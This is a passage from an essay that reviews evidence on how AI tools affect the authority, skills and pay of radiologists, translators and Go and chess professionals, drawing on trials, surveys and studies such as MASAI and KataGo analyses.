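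*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists worked in the AI-supported group. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists could see from the start. One radiologist read mammograms with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the researchers told radiologists to keep these marks hidden until they had finished their own reading. The radiologists then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. They could also take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists reassessed it. For mammograms in roughly the top 1% of risk, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

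Cancers that screening misses often appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these cancers, along with sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it cleared).

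| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

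Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening met their standard, though the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested one AI product in one country that recalls unusually few women.

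The software took over the decision about how many radiologists would read each woman's images. For about nine women in ten, it removed the second opinion. Its scores also influenced the remaining reader, as the researchers intended. They wanted radiologists to be less inclined to recall low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones, which they call a "beneficial bias".

The radiologists still decided which women to recall. The software placed 655 mammograms in the highest risk group, where the instructions favoured recall, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised the total number of recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues regard this as proof that radiologists should have the final say. It certainly shows that the radiologists were making real decisions. But no group in the trial relied on the software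 alone, so the trial cannot establish how many cancers the radiologists found that the software would have missed, or how many they dismissed.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reviews several studies from elsewhere with similar results. In Germany, the PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, while radiologists' workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

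### When the software is wrong

A radiologist who overrides hundreds of the software's false alarms may still accept its other mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments that tested this. In the clearest one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

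| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures overstate the danger in a real clinic, because real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and nobody's health depended on the answers in the experiment. The experiment also compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap reflects how much the good advice helped.

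An eye-tracking experiment made the more useful comparison, between bad advice and none. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many AI errors. Still, the result points to a problem that may not show up at all in an override rate, because a radiologist who rejects many false alarms can also overlook a cancer that the AI didn't flag.

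Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not protect doctors from this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately about written cases. Because all of the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

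Despite these results, sensitivity rose in MASAI, probably because most of its radiologists had years of experience and looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks. The software's errors were presumably also rare enough for its benefits to outweigh them. The experiments show that automation bias exists among image readers, but MASAI suggests that a well-designed procedure can still improve results overall.

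Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, proposes a simple check for the bias. She told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts the AI's result 99 times out of 100 and the AI is known to be right only 95% of the time, a supervisor should talk to that radiologist. This would catch someone who accepts everything, but would miss a radiologist who rejects the right number of results but the wrong ones. Few doctors receive much training for this kind of judgement. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, more than a quarter said they had received no training about AI, and only 11% said they had received a lot.

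### Are doctors losing the skill?

Unlike automation bias, which affects doctors while they use AI, deskilling would affect their later work without it. The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez examines in detail, looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

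It is hard to believe that experienced doctors forgot so much in three months. The patients may have differed, or the season may have mattered. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the groups, but they did not assign procedures at random. The doctors may also have got used to the AI's prompts and been less vigilant without them, which might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The loss also has to be weighed against what the AI adds. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital may benefit overall if the AI is always running, but may not if the system fails or is used only in some rooms.

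Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied a slower change they call "intuition rust". They spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had introduced an AI system for planning radiation treatment. The group included 15 radiation oncologists (who treat cancer with radiation), 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the doses) and 8 administrators, but no radiologists. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff use the system in 52 sessions.

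By the hospital's own measures, the system succeeded, making planning 15% faster and plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", explaining that he less often sensed immediately when something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Staff also worried about their standing as experts. They had at first called the system a teammate, but some later feared becoming "button-pushers" or "AI babysitters". A few kept in practice by planning one case a week without the system or by betting coffee on what it would recommend.

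The study is much better evidence of how staff felt than of how much skill they lost. The only test of skill was informal. A couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to, but the paper gives no times from before or after. There was no comparison group. Partway through, the researchers also changed the system they were studying by adding a feature that showed staff who had made each decision and why. The paper is careless with some details, such as listing 12 physicists, numbered P01 to P12, but quoting a P14. Nobody found that patients received worse treatment.

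Newcomers may be at greater risk than experienced doctors because they could fail to learn a skill at all, which Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's answer, much as MASAI's radiologists did before they turned on the AI's marks. At Main Finance, by contrast, newcomers had no way to practise the skill their older colleagues were losing.

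### Should a radiologist look at every image?

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. But in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal with no radiologist involved. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first such clearance in breast screening. An earlier version of the software was approved as an independent second reader. The new certificate allows the software to close examinations it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads all the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This could affect many women, since Vara (2026) says that more than half of Germany's organised breast screening runs on its platform, which handles over 250,000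 screenings a month. Outside breast screening, the European Union had already cleared a tool that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*.

People argue for autonomous reading because radiologists are scarce and almost all screening mammograms are normal (about 97%, by Vara's figure). The commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that applied AI to 30,724 past examinations. The study estimated that letting AI sort the examinations first could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Dropping the second reader could save at most half of the reading, so a 70% cut would leave many images without any human reader. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, as standard reading did in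 MASAI, a loss of 2.7% is about one cancer for every 7,400 women screened. Radiologists already miss many more than that. But the estimate was calculated from old records, and nobody has run a randomised trial in which software alone cleared women.

In *AI Reads First*, the surgeon Robin Blackstone (2026) makes a broader case against keeping AI away from images. Blackstone is responding to William Boonn and Woojin Kim, two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania who want AI to take over paperwork while humans keep reading the images. Blackstone points out that radiologists miss an important finding in 3 or 4 of every 100 studies, a rate that has hardly changed since 1949, and that less paperwork would mainly let them read faster. In one experiment, five radiologists missed a major finding in 6 of 60 scans at their normal pace and in 16 of 60 at twice that pace.

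Blackstone is right that speed has a downside and that a human reader is not automatically the safe choice. But radiologists in MASAI read the easy mammograms as well as the hard ones, while the essay, which relies heavily on MASAI, says that the AI read first and the human read the hard ones. MASAI is strong evidence for dropping the second radiologist from most mammograms, but it provides very little evidence about dropping the first.

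Langlotz gives the best-known argument for having a human read every image. Suppose software detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologist will still find some of the nodules the software misses, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. Out of 1,000 nodules, the software would find 950. If their mistakes were independent, the radiologist would find 45 of the remaining 50, for a total of 995.

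This depends on the radiologist looking just as carefully at an image that the software has passed, and the eye-tracking experiment suggests that many don't. A radiologist who sees "low risk" first and then glances at the image adds much less than the arithmetic implies. Anyone who wants a human to check every image for safety should therefore also want that human to read at least some of the images before seeing the AI's verdict. This takes up more of the time that AI was supposed to save.

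Having a doctor review every case also does not reveal whether a system is failing overall. Sánchez describes an American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not judge how the program performed across thousands of patients. Vara's monitoring system addresses this problem more directly than a doctor's signature would, because it tracks the software's daily performance and changes in the mammography machines at each site.

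However, if the software wrongly clears a woman and no radiologist reads her mammogram, the screening programme may not find out until she notices a lump or returns for her next mammogram. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images, without telling them which ones, would give an earlier warning with much less work than reading them all. Until such results are available, the case for having at least one radiologist read every mammogram seems stronger, but mainly because evidence is missing, not because radiologists have proved better than the software at clearing normal images.

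### Drafted reports and the new practices

Vara's software takes normal cases away from radiologists entirely. Nobody signs for those cases, so they leave no ceremonial role behind. A tool that writes the radiologist's report is more likely to leave one. In June 2026 the FDA gave one such tool, Aidoc's First Read, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the review of a device but does not approve it. First Read analyses chest X-rays and writes a preliminary report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software in November.

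A radiologist using a detection tool still has to decide what the whole image shows, whereas a drafted report already contains a conclusion that the radiologist can accept by signing. Working from a draft resembles post-editing in translation, and it removes one of MASAI's safeguards if the radiologist reads the draft before looking at the image.

*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Aidoc has tested First Read in a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, in which independent specialists did not know which reports had used it. Such a study can measure the quality of the final reports, but showing whether radiologists still check the drafts would require a test in which some drafts contain known errors.

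Business incentives could reduce a radiologist's final read to a signature, as has happened with some insurance doctors who sign refusals in bulk, so this possibility is worth testing soon. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" practices, which build their work around AI, claim to make radiologists more efficient and in some cases to improve diagnosis. The American payment rule requires a physician's final read, but a practice that is paid for each scan earns more if its radiologists finish sooner.

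### How ceremonial is the profession today?

On present evidence, radiologists still make the central decisions in their work. Most American radiologists did not use AI routinely in 2025, and those who do usually have a tool that flags something for them to interpret. Sweden's radiologists gave up control over who gets a second opinion, but they still decided whom to recall and overruled the software hundreds of times.

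Their pay has also held up, and there is little sign that hospitals value them less. There is less evidence about their sense of purpose. The radiation-treatment staff who feared becoming button-pushers work in a related field, while radiologists themselves complain of overwork. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists must read more studies every year for lower payments per study and "get really, really burnt out". He used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. At that pace, a radiologist can have very little time to exercise their full authority over every image, and would find it hard to reject a well-written draft.

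## Translators

Post-editing, the correction of machine translations, spread after 2016, when neural machine translation began to produce drafts fluent enough to be worth correcting. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 increased its use further. By 2025, more than half of language companies' projects involved machine translation, according to a European industry survey that Girletti and Lefer summarise in *Lost in compensation* (2025). Much of this work reaches freelancers through agencies, which machine-translate a client's text and send the draft out for correction.

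A post-editor can usually change any word of the draft and so has far more say than the loan consultants at Main Finance. But agencies sometimes lock parts of a text, a practice that American translators criticised in a survey by Jiménez-Crespo (*Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies*, 2025). More often, translators lose control over the terms of the job. The agency decides that a machine will write the first version, how soon the translator must return it, and how much to pay for the correction.

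### What post-editing pays

Girletti and Lefer surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. Agencies there paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 a word for post-editing. A few instead paid about €33 an hour for post-editing.

Suppose an agency needs a 6,000-word manual translated, and the translator normally manages 400 words an hour. The rates below come from the survey, but the job and the speeds are invented.

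| Task | Hours needed | Fee if paid by the word | Earnings per hour | Fee if paid €33 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 15 | €600 | €40 | not offered |
| Post-editing a good draft | 6 | €360 | €60 | €198 |
| Post-editing a mediocre draft | 9 | €360 | €40 | €297 |
| Post-editing a poor draft | 12 | €360 | €30 | €396 |

At €0.10 a word for translating and €0.06 for post-editing, a translator must post-edit at least 1.67 times as fast as they translate to earn as much per hour. The translator therefore bears the cost of a bad draft. When the agency pays by the hour, it bears that cost and keeps all the savings from a good draft. A translator who translates 400 words an hour would then earn €33 an hour, less than the €40 from translating, however good the machine was. One who translates 300 words an hour earns only €30 from translating and would gain from the hourly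 scheme.

Even a good machine draft helps the translator only if there is enough other work. The job now pays €360 instead of €600 and takes six hours instead of 15. The translator could earn €900 in the original 15 hours by filling the other nine with similar jobs, but would earn 40% less than before if there were none.

These figures are rough because the hourly rate is based on only seven answers and the averages cover many languages and subjects. They also leave out the discounts agencies commonly take for text similar to earlier translations. In the Belgian survey, these discounts applied to 81% of the per-word post-editing arrangements.

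Most of the Belgian freelancers thought an hourly rate suited post-editing best, but agencies usually paid them by the word. Girletti and Lefer also surveyed 194 freelancers in Switzerland, who did most of their post-editing for direct clients. They mostly charged by the hour, at about 94 Swiss francs, slightly more than they charged for revising a human translation. The amount means little elsewhere because Switzerland is expensive, but the comparison with revision suggests that post-editing pays badly in Belgium because of who sets the price, not because of the task itself.

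### Earnings and the supply of work

*Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of earnings, based on an October 2023 survey of 216 British freelancers. Their median profit, adjusted to full-time hours, was £28,125 a year. The median salary in Britain was £29,500 for people without a degree and £45,000 for people with a postgraduate degree, which 70% of these translators had. About 57% were dissatisfied with their income. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so these figures are more a baseline than a measure of generative AI's effects.

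Most later surveys show worsening conditions for translators. In 2024, the European industry survey recorded its first overall fall in both prices and activity among freelancers. A year later, 23% of the 654 freelancers who answered were considering leaving the profession. Among those with less than two years' experience, the share who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% to 41%. Girletti and Lefer also mention a European survey from 2024 with more positive results, in which about 70% of 600 respondents said their rates had held steady or risen, and only 35.5% reported having less work.

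For the most recent large survey, *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional order in November and December 2025, and 175 finished the questionnaire. Many said they had lost work because of AI, and most reported that their work had moved towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it and another 17.8% were undecided. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's major employer of translators, has announced it will cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

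For 2026 there is little evidence beyond anecdote. In *Poll*, a discussion on the translators' website ProZ that July, one translator reported a drop in monthly income of 67% to 75% since January. Another said that income had more than halved and that most requests were now for post-editing. People with a grievance are more likely to post on a forum or answer a survey about AI, which may make things look worse than they are, but surveys of translators also miss those who have already given up, which may have the opposite effect. None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they can show that many translators are struggling but not how much the average translator has lost.

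### Pressure on prices before ChatGPT

Translators had complained about pay and technology long before generative AI. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*, note similar discontent in the 1990s, when software for reusing old translations became common, and in the 2010s, when post-editing (correcting machine translations) spread. Guerberof Arenas (2013), in *What do professional translators think about post-editing?*, found mixed feelings among 24 translators who had tried it. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a French survey in which 57% of respondents were refusing post-editing jobs by 2022 because they found the work dull or the pay too low.

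Translators also had little power to raise their prices. *Freelance Translator Rates*, which draws on a British survey from early 2023, found that many did not raise their rates regularly for fear of losing clients, which amounts to a pay cut when other prices are rising. In Penet and colleagues' survey, 82% felt they had little or no power to negotiate higher rates. Asked about their income, translators gave 71 negative explanations. In 33 of these they blamed a shrinking market, and in 15 they blamed agencies. Only five answers to that question mentioned technology explicitly, although AI may be one reason the market was shrinking.

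The contrast between Belgium and Switzerland also suggests that technology is only part of the explanation. Freelancers in both countries can lose work to the same machines, but 60% of the Swiss freelancers were satisfied with their income, compared with 38% of the Belgians. Almost all the Swiss translators had direct clients, and fewer than half worked for agencies. The Belgians relied much more on agencies, which paid less in both countries. The Swiss sample was also older and more experienced, which may account for some of the difference.

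AI has probably weakened translators' already poor bargaining position. An agency that already sets the price can use a machine draft as a reason to lower it, even if the draft saves the translator little time. Lost work is easier to attribute to AI than low rates are, because a client satisfied with raw machine output no longer needs a translator at any price. In interviews from 2025 with a group of mostly Chinese translators, about half reported lower rates, tighter deadlines or less work, and considered the effects more severe than those of earlier machine translation.

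### Control over the tools and control over the job

In May 2024, Jiménez Crespo asked 41 American translators to rate their control over the technology they used, from 0 to 100 (*Exploring professional translators' attitudes towards control and autonomy*, 2024). On average, they rated it 76, but they expected it to be 47 on a future platform with AI built in.

British translators seemed to feel less in control of their work than British academics. In August and September 2024, Sakamoto and colleagues surveyed 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, about 70% of whom worked in Britain. The members averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale for control at work, slightly below neutral. British academics, the comparison group, had scored 3.45 in 2019. The translators scored better than the academics on every other measure, including stress and work-life balance.

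The two surveys measured different things, which may explain the gap. The Americans rated their control over software, and a freelancer working alone can often switch off the machine's suggestions. The British questions were about control over the working environment as a whole. A translator can have control over the tools but very little over deadlines. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that freelancers have too little say in how their work is arranged.

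The Americans seem to have seen it this way too. When Jiménez-Crespo asked who would be in control if they were not, they mostly named other people, such as software developers, agencies and clients, rather than the AI. Some understood autonomy as the freedom to refuse a job that required a particular tool, which is less useful to a translator who is short of work. The sample was very small, and Jiménez-Crespo recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, so the exact scores matter less than the expected decline.

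### Fulfilling work in a bad job

In Penet and colleagues' survey, 69.3% of the freelancers found their work very or somewhat fulfilling, but the researchers concluded that job quality was poor. They sorted the translators' written comments under seven headings that an EU agency uses to assess jobs: earnings, prospects, working time, use of skills, intensity, and the social and physical environment. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones under every heading except working time, where translators liked being able to choose their own hours. About 80% of the comments on earnings and 70% of those on prospects were negative.

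Some of this contradiction comes from the method. People with complaints tend to write more, and the researchers applied the seven headings afterwards instead of asking about them directly. When translators were asked directly about their working conditions, 53% were satisfied and 29% were dissatisfied. The low earnings are harder to attribute to the method. The Belgian survey shows a similar split, with 64% satisfied with their job overall but 38% satisfied with their income.

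Translators can love translating and still dislike the terms on which they do it. Their work still uses a range of skills and matters to someone, and both features make work motivating in Hackman and Oldham's formula. Many of those surveyed also still did a lot of ordinary translation. Among the institute's members, post-editing made up an average of 23.5% of translation work, and a third did none at all. Their average response to "I enjoy doing post-editing work" was 2.36 out of 5. Much of the fulfilment may therefore come from the part of the job that has not yet been automated.

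If so, fulfilment should fall as post-editing grows. Members who did more post-editing were more likely to feel that their skills were going to waste, and they reported less control, lower wellbeing and less fair pay. They were also more positive about translation technology. But these are only correlations. A translator who has lost good clients may accept more post-editing as a result, and would be unhappy even without it.

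Penet and colleagues worry that love of the work hides how bad the job has become, because people put up with conditions that would otherwise make them leave. Another of their results supports this. Most of the translators found the work fulfilling, but 48% said they were unlikely to recommend it as a career, and only 26.5% were likely to.

### When AI does not threaten identity

Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, found less distress than the British surveys suggest. In March and April 2025 they interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese. Twenty-six of the 41 said generative AI had hardly disturbed their professional identity, ten felt AI had eroded it, and five had redefined what they did. Some of those whose view of themselves had changed used terms such as "supervisors" or "word surgeons". Novices were more likely to call themselves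 "brick carriers" or "scapegoats". One translator of video games had seen his creative work credited to AI, a loss of authorship that some programmers also describe.

Mao and Zheng then analysed survey answers from 268 translators who used generative AI. Those who rated themselves better at understanding, using and checking it were less dissatisfied with their jobs. They also reported less harm to their identity when they used it for difficult tasks, such as creative work or judging a translation's quality. Experienced translators felt less threatened than newcomers when AI took over some of their workload, but more threatened when it seemed to contribute something valuable.

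Knowing how to use AI may protect a translator's identity, but this study is weak evidence that training would help much. Its statistical model explained 8.5% of the variation in job dissatisfaction and only 1.6% of the variation in loss of status, so other factors account for most of what makes translators feel worse off. The researchers also used a looser standard of statistical significance than usual. The effect may run the other way, with people who are content with AI taking more trouble to learn it. The study also left out 84 translators who did not use generative AI, some of whom may have avoided it because they felt threatened.

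The translators in this study had mostly chosen to use AI, which may matter more than how well they understood it. A translator who writes the instructions, compares several versions and discards the bad ones is still deciding how to translate the text. Much of that is already decided when an agency sends a translator a finished draft to work on at a lower rate. This difference could explain why Mao and Zheng's interviewees were calmer than the British translators, although the two groups also differed in country, age and languages.

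### Who keeps more authority

Literary translators seem to keep their status even when they are poorly paid. In a 2018 Finnish study that Girletti and Lefer describe, literary translators earned less than business and audiovisual translators but still rated their own status highly. The study predates ChatGPT, so it shows only that translators' status need not follow their income. Audiovisual translators are in a weaker position. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) found that their working conditions were precarious despite high levels of education, and that experience had little connection to income.

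Translators employed by governments and international organisations are salaried, so a faster machine does not immediately reduce their pay. They risk losing their posts instead, as the cuts at Canada's Translation Bureau show. Mao and Zheng's interviewees described an internet company that had closed its translation department and a state-owned enterprise that had given its translators secretarial duties.

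Having direct clients probably protects freelancers' authority better than a title does. Sakamoto and colleagues found that translators with more direct clients reported more control and fairer pay, and were less willing to take on post-editing. Fellows, the institute's highest grade of member, were the least willing, presumably because they can afford to refuse. In the Quebec survey, 92% of the translators who described themselves were certified, but their work was still moving towards post-editing.

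New translators may also find it harder to become certified. The degrees that lead to the title in Quebec must include a work placement, so students need working translators to supervise them. Of the 48 respondents able to supervise students, 23 said that AI had made them less willing or no longer willing to do so. That is a small sample. Machines also now translate the simple texts that trainees used to learn on.

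### What does a certified translator's signature check?

Quebec's title certifies the translator but does not show how carefully they checked a particular text. In many countries, courts and immigration offices also ask for a signed statement that a specific translation is accurate. If a machine wrote the draft, the recipient cannot tell from the signature whether the translator compared every sentence with the original or only checked that the result read well.

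Translators can reasonably be expected to check the text properly, because they can change anything in it, are trained to notice errors, and may have to answer for them by name. Many official documents, such as birth certificates, are also short and easy to compare line by line.

But mistakes are harder to spot in fluent drafts, and paying by the word rewards translators for checking less carefully. In the invented job above, a translator who spends six hours on the mediocre draft instead of the nine it needs earns €60 an hour instead of €40. Some agencies have considered paying according to how much the translator changes, which could be worse, because a translator who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong would earn very little. An hourly rate removes both problems if the agency allows enough hours.

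The override rate would not settle the question, since a translator might improve the style of every paragraph and still not notice that the machine left out a "not". Nobody seems to have planted such errors in drafts, given them to certified translators under different pay schemes, and counted how many errors remain. Until someone does, the signature is good evidence that a qualified person has accepted responsibility for the translation, but much weaker evidence that the translation is correct. A court that relies on the signature would learn more by also asking how long the translator spent on the text.

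## Chess and Go professionals

Chess and Go professionals still choose their own moves in competition, although machines have long played better than any human. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), top chess players reported by the early 2000s that they could not beat the best programs on an ordinary PC. Computers took longer to master Go because its 19 × 19 board offers many more possible moves. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

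Chess and Go players still choose their own moves because the rules forbid help from a machine during a game, but they have lost authority over what counts as a good move. Once, only another strong player could credibly tell a champion that a move was a mistake. Now any spectator can check the move with an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. In radiology, by contrast, the professionals are expected to check the machine's work. The official broadcast of the 2026 world chess championship in Geneva has three well-known grandmasters as commentators, but it also shows viewers AI estimates of each player's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026).

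Spectators can put too much trust in these win estimates. In a 2024 semi-final of the Senko Cup, a women's Go tournament, Choi Jeong won after AI had put her chance of losing at 97.8% (Asia Business Daily's *Choi Jeong 9-dan Overturns 97.8% AI-Predicted Defeat in Do-or-Die Match*). Engines learn to estimate winning chances largely by playing against themselves, so their estimates suit games between engines better than games between tired people.

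### Lee Sedol's retirement

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move that its engineers estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later called the program creative. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to a later version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

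Lee retired in 2019 and explained why in an interview with the Korean journalist Yeon (2026), published as *I Too Lost My Job to AI*. He had hoped to advance the game and inspire other players, but felt he could not lead them when he had to follow AI himself. He had learned Go as an art, which he thought should have no right answers, and now players studied from what amounted to an answer sheet.

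Lee lost his purpose, although nobody had dismissed him or taken away his title and he could still have chosen his own moves. Few professionals ever had that kind of purpose, since most had always followed someone else's ideas. Shin Jin-seo, the current number one, has never led the game as Lee hoped to, but seems content. He told MIT Technology Review that AI gave him "a reason to keep improving", according to excerpts in Matovic's forum thread *Article* (2026).

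Lee has since become more hopeful. In September 2026 he said that professionals who had studied AI for years were beginning to play human Go again, as Jang (2026) reports in *The More You Use AI, the More New 'Human Moves' Appear*. He also credited AI with making Shin Jin-seo so much stronger than him that Lee would now need a handicap. He was speaking at an AI conference, which may have encouraged optimism.

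### Training with KataGo

Professionals now train every day with programs such as KataGo, which anyone can download. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choices more than 37% of the time. A match rate of 37% does not show that a player is copying AI. In a database of professional games since 1950, most of them played before strong Go programs existed, about 40% of moves matched KataGo's first choice. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the database figure covers only the first 60 moves of each game.

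The evidence of imitation is much stronger in the opening. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in each corner of the board in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. After the first strong program became public in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7%.

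The researchers also squared each pattern's share and added up the results, a standard measure of concentration. The total rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The best players converged the most. Professionals also spent less time on these opening patterns and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare with a machine, so some of the room for invention may have moved to the middle of the game.

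AI has also made elite training easier to get. Women had little access to the groups in which top male players studied together. Digital Watch reports that several women have now reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time. One female player told MIT Technology Review that analysing men's games with AI made the men seem less infallible. It is plausible that AI training helped women advance, but the evidence comes from a few careers rather than a study of results.

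AI gives players very little explanation of its moves, however. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, told the same magazine that top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* calls reviewing a game with an engine "hollow" compared with discussing it with another person.

### Did professionals get better?

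*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each move and compared the human's move with the program's best. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016.

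Memorising the machine's moves could have produced this improvement, so the researchers looked at moves that memory could not easily explain. Quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, and among moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that appears in no earlier game in the database, so players have to think for themselves.

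Players also began leaving known sequences earlier, and their novel moves improved. Before 2016, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one on the study's quality index. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09. This increase in novelty is compatible with the convergence of openings, because a game can combine popular corner patterns in a way nobody has tried before.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined a shorter period in more detail, using 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in major games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs became public, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the machine's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%, smaller. Players made fewer serious errors, and younger players improved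 more than older ones. Less skilled professionals gained the most, which does not fit Lee's impression that AI is widening the gaps between players.

Neither study had a comparison group, but two other pieces of evidence suggest that the programs caused the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found that Korean professionals improved little after merely watching AlphaGo's games. The gains came after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show players how the program would respond to each alternative move. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of Korean professionals doing military service, who had no access to these programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

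The results are encouraging for anyone worried about deskilling. Go players kept practising without the machine because the rules required it, and their play improved. Loan consultants at Main Finance never get such practice, and post-editors get less of it as their work shifts away from translation. But better play did not make the average Go professional more successful, because one player still loses each game.

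### Chess since Deep Blue

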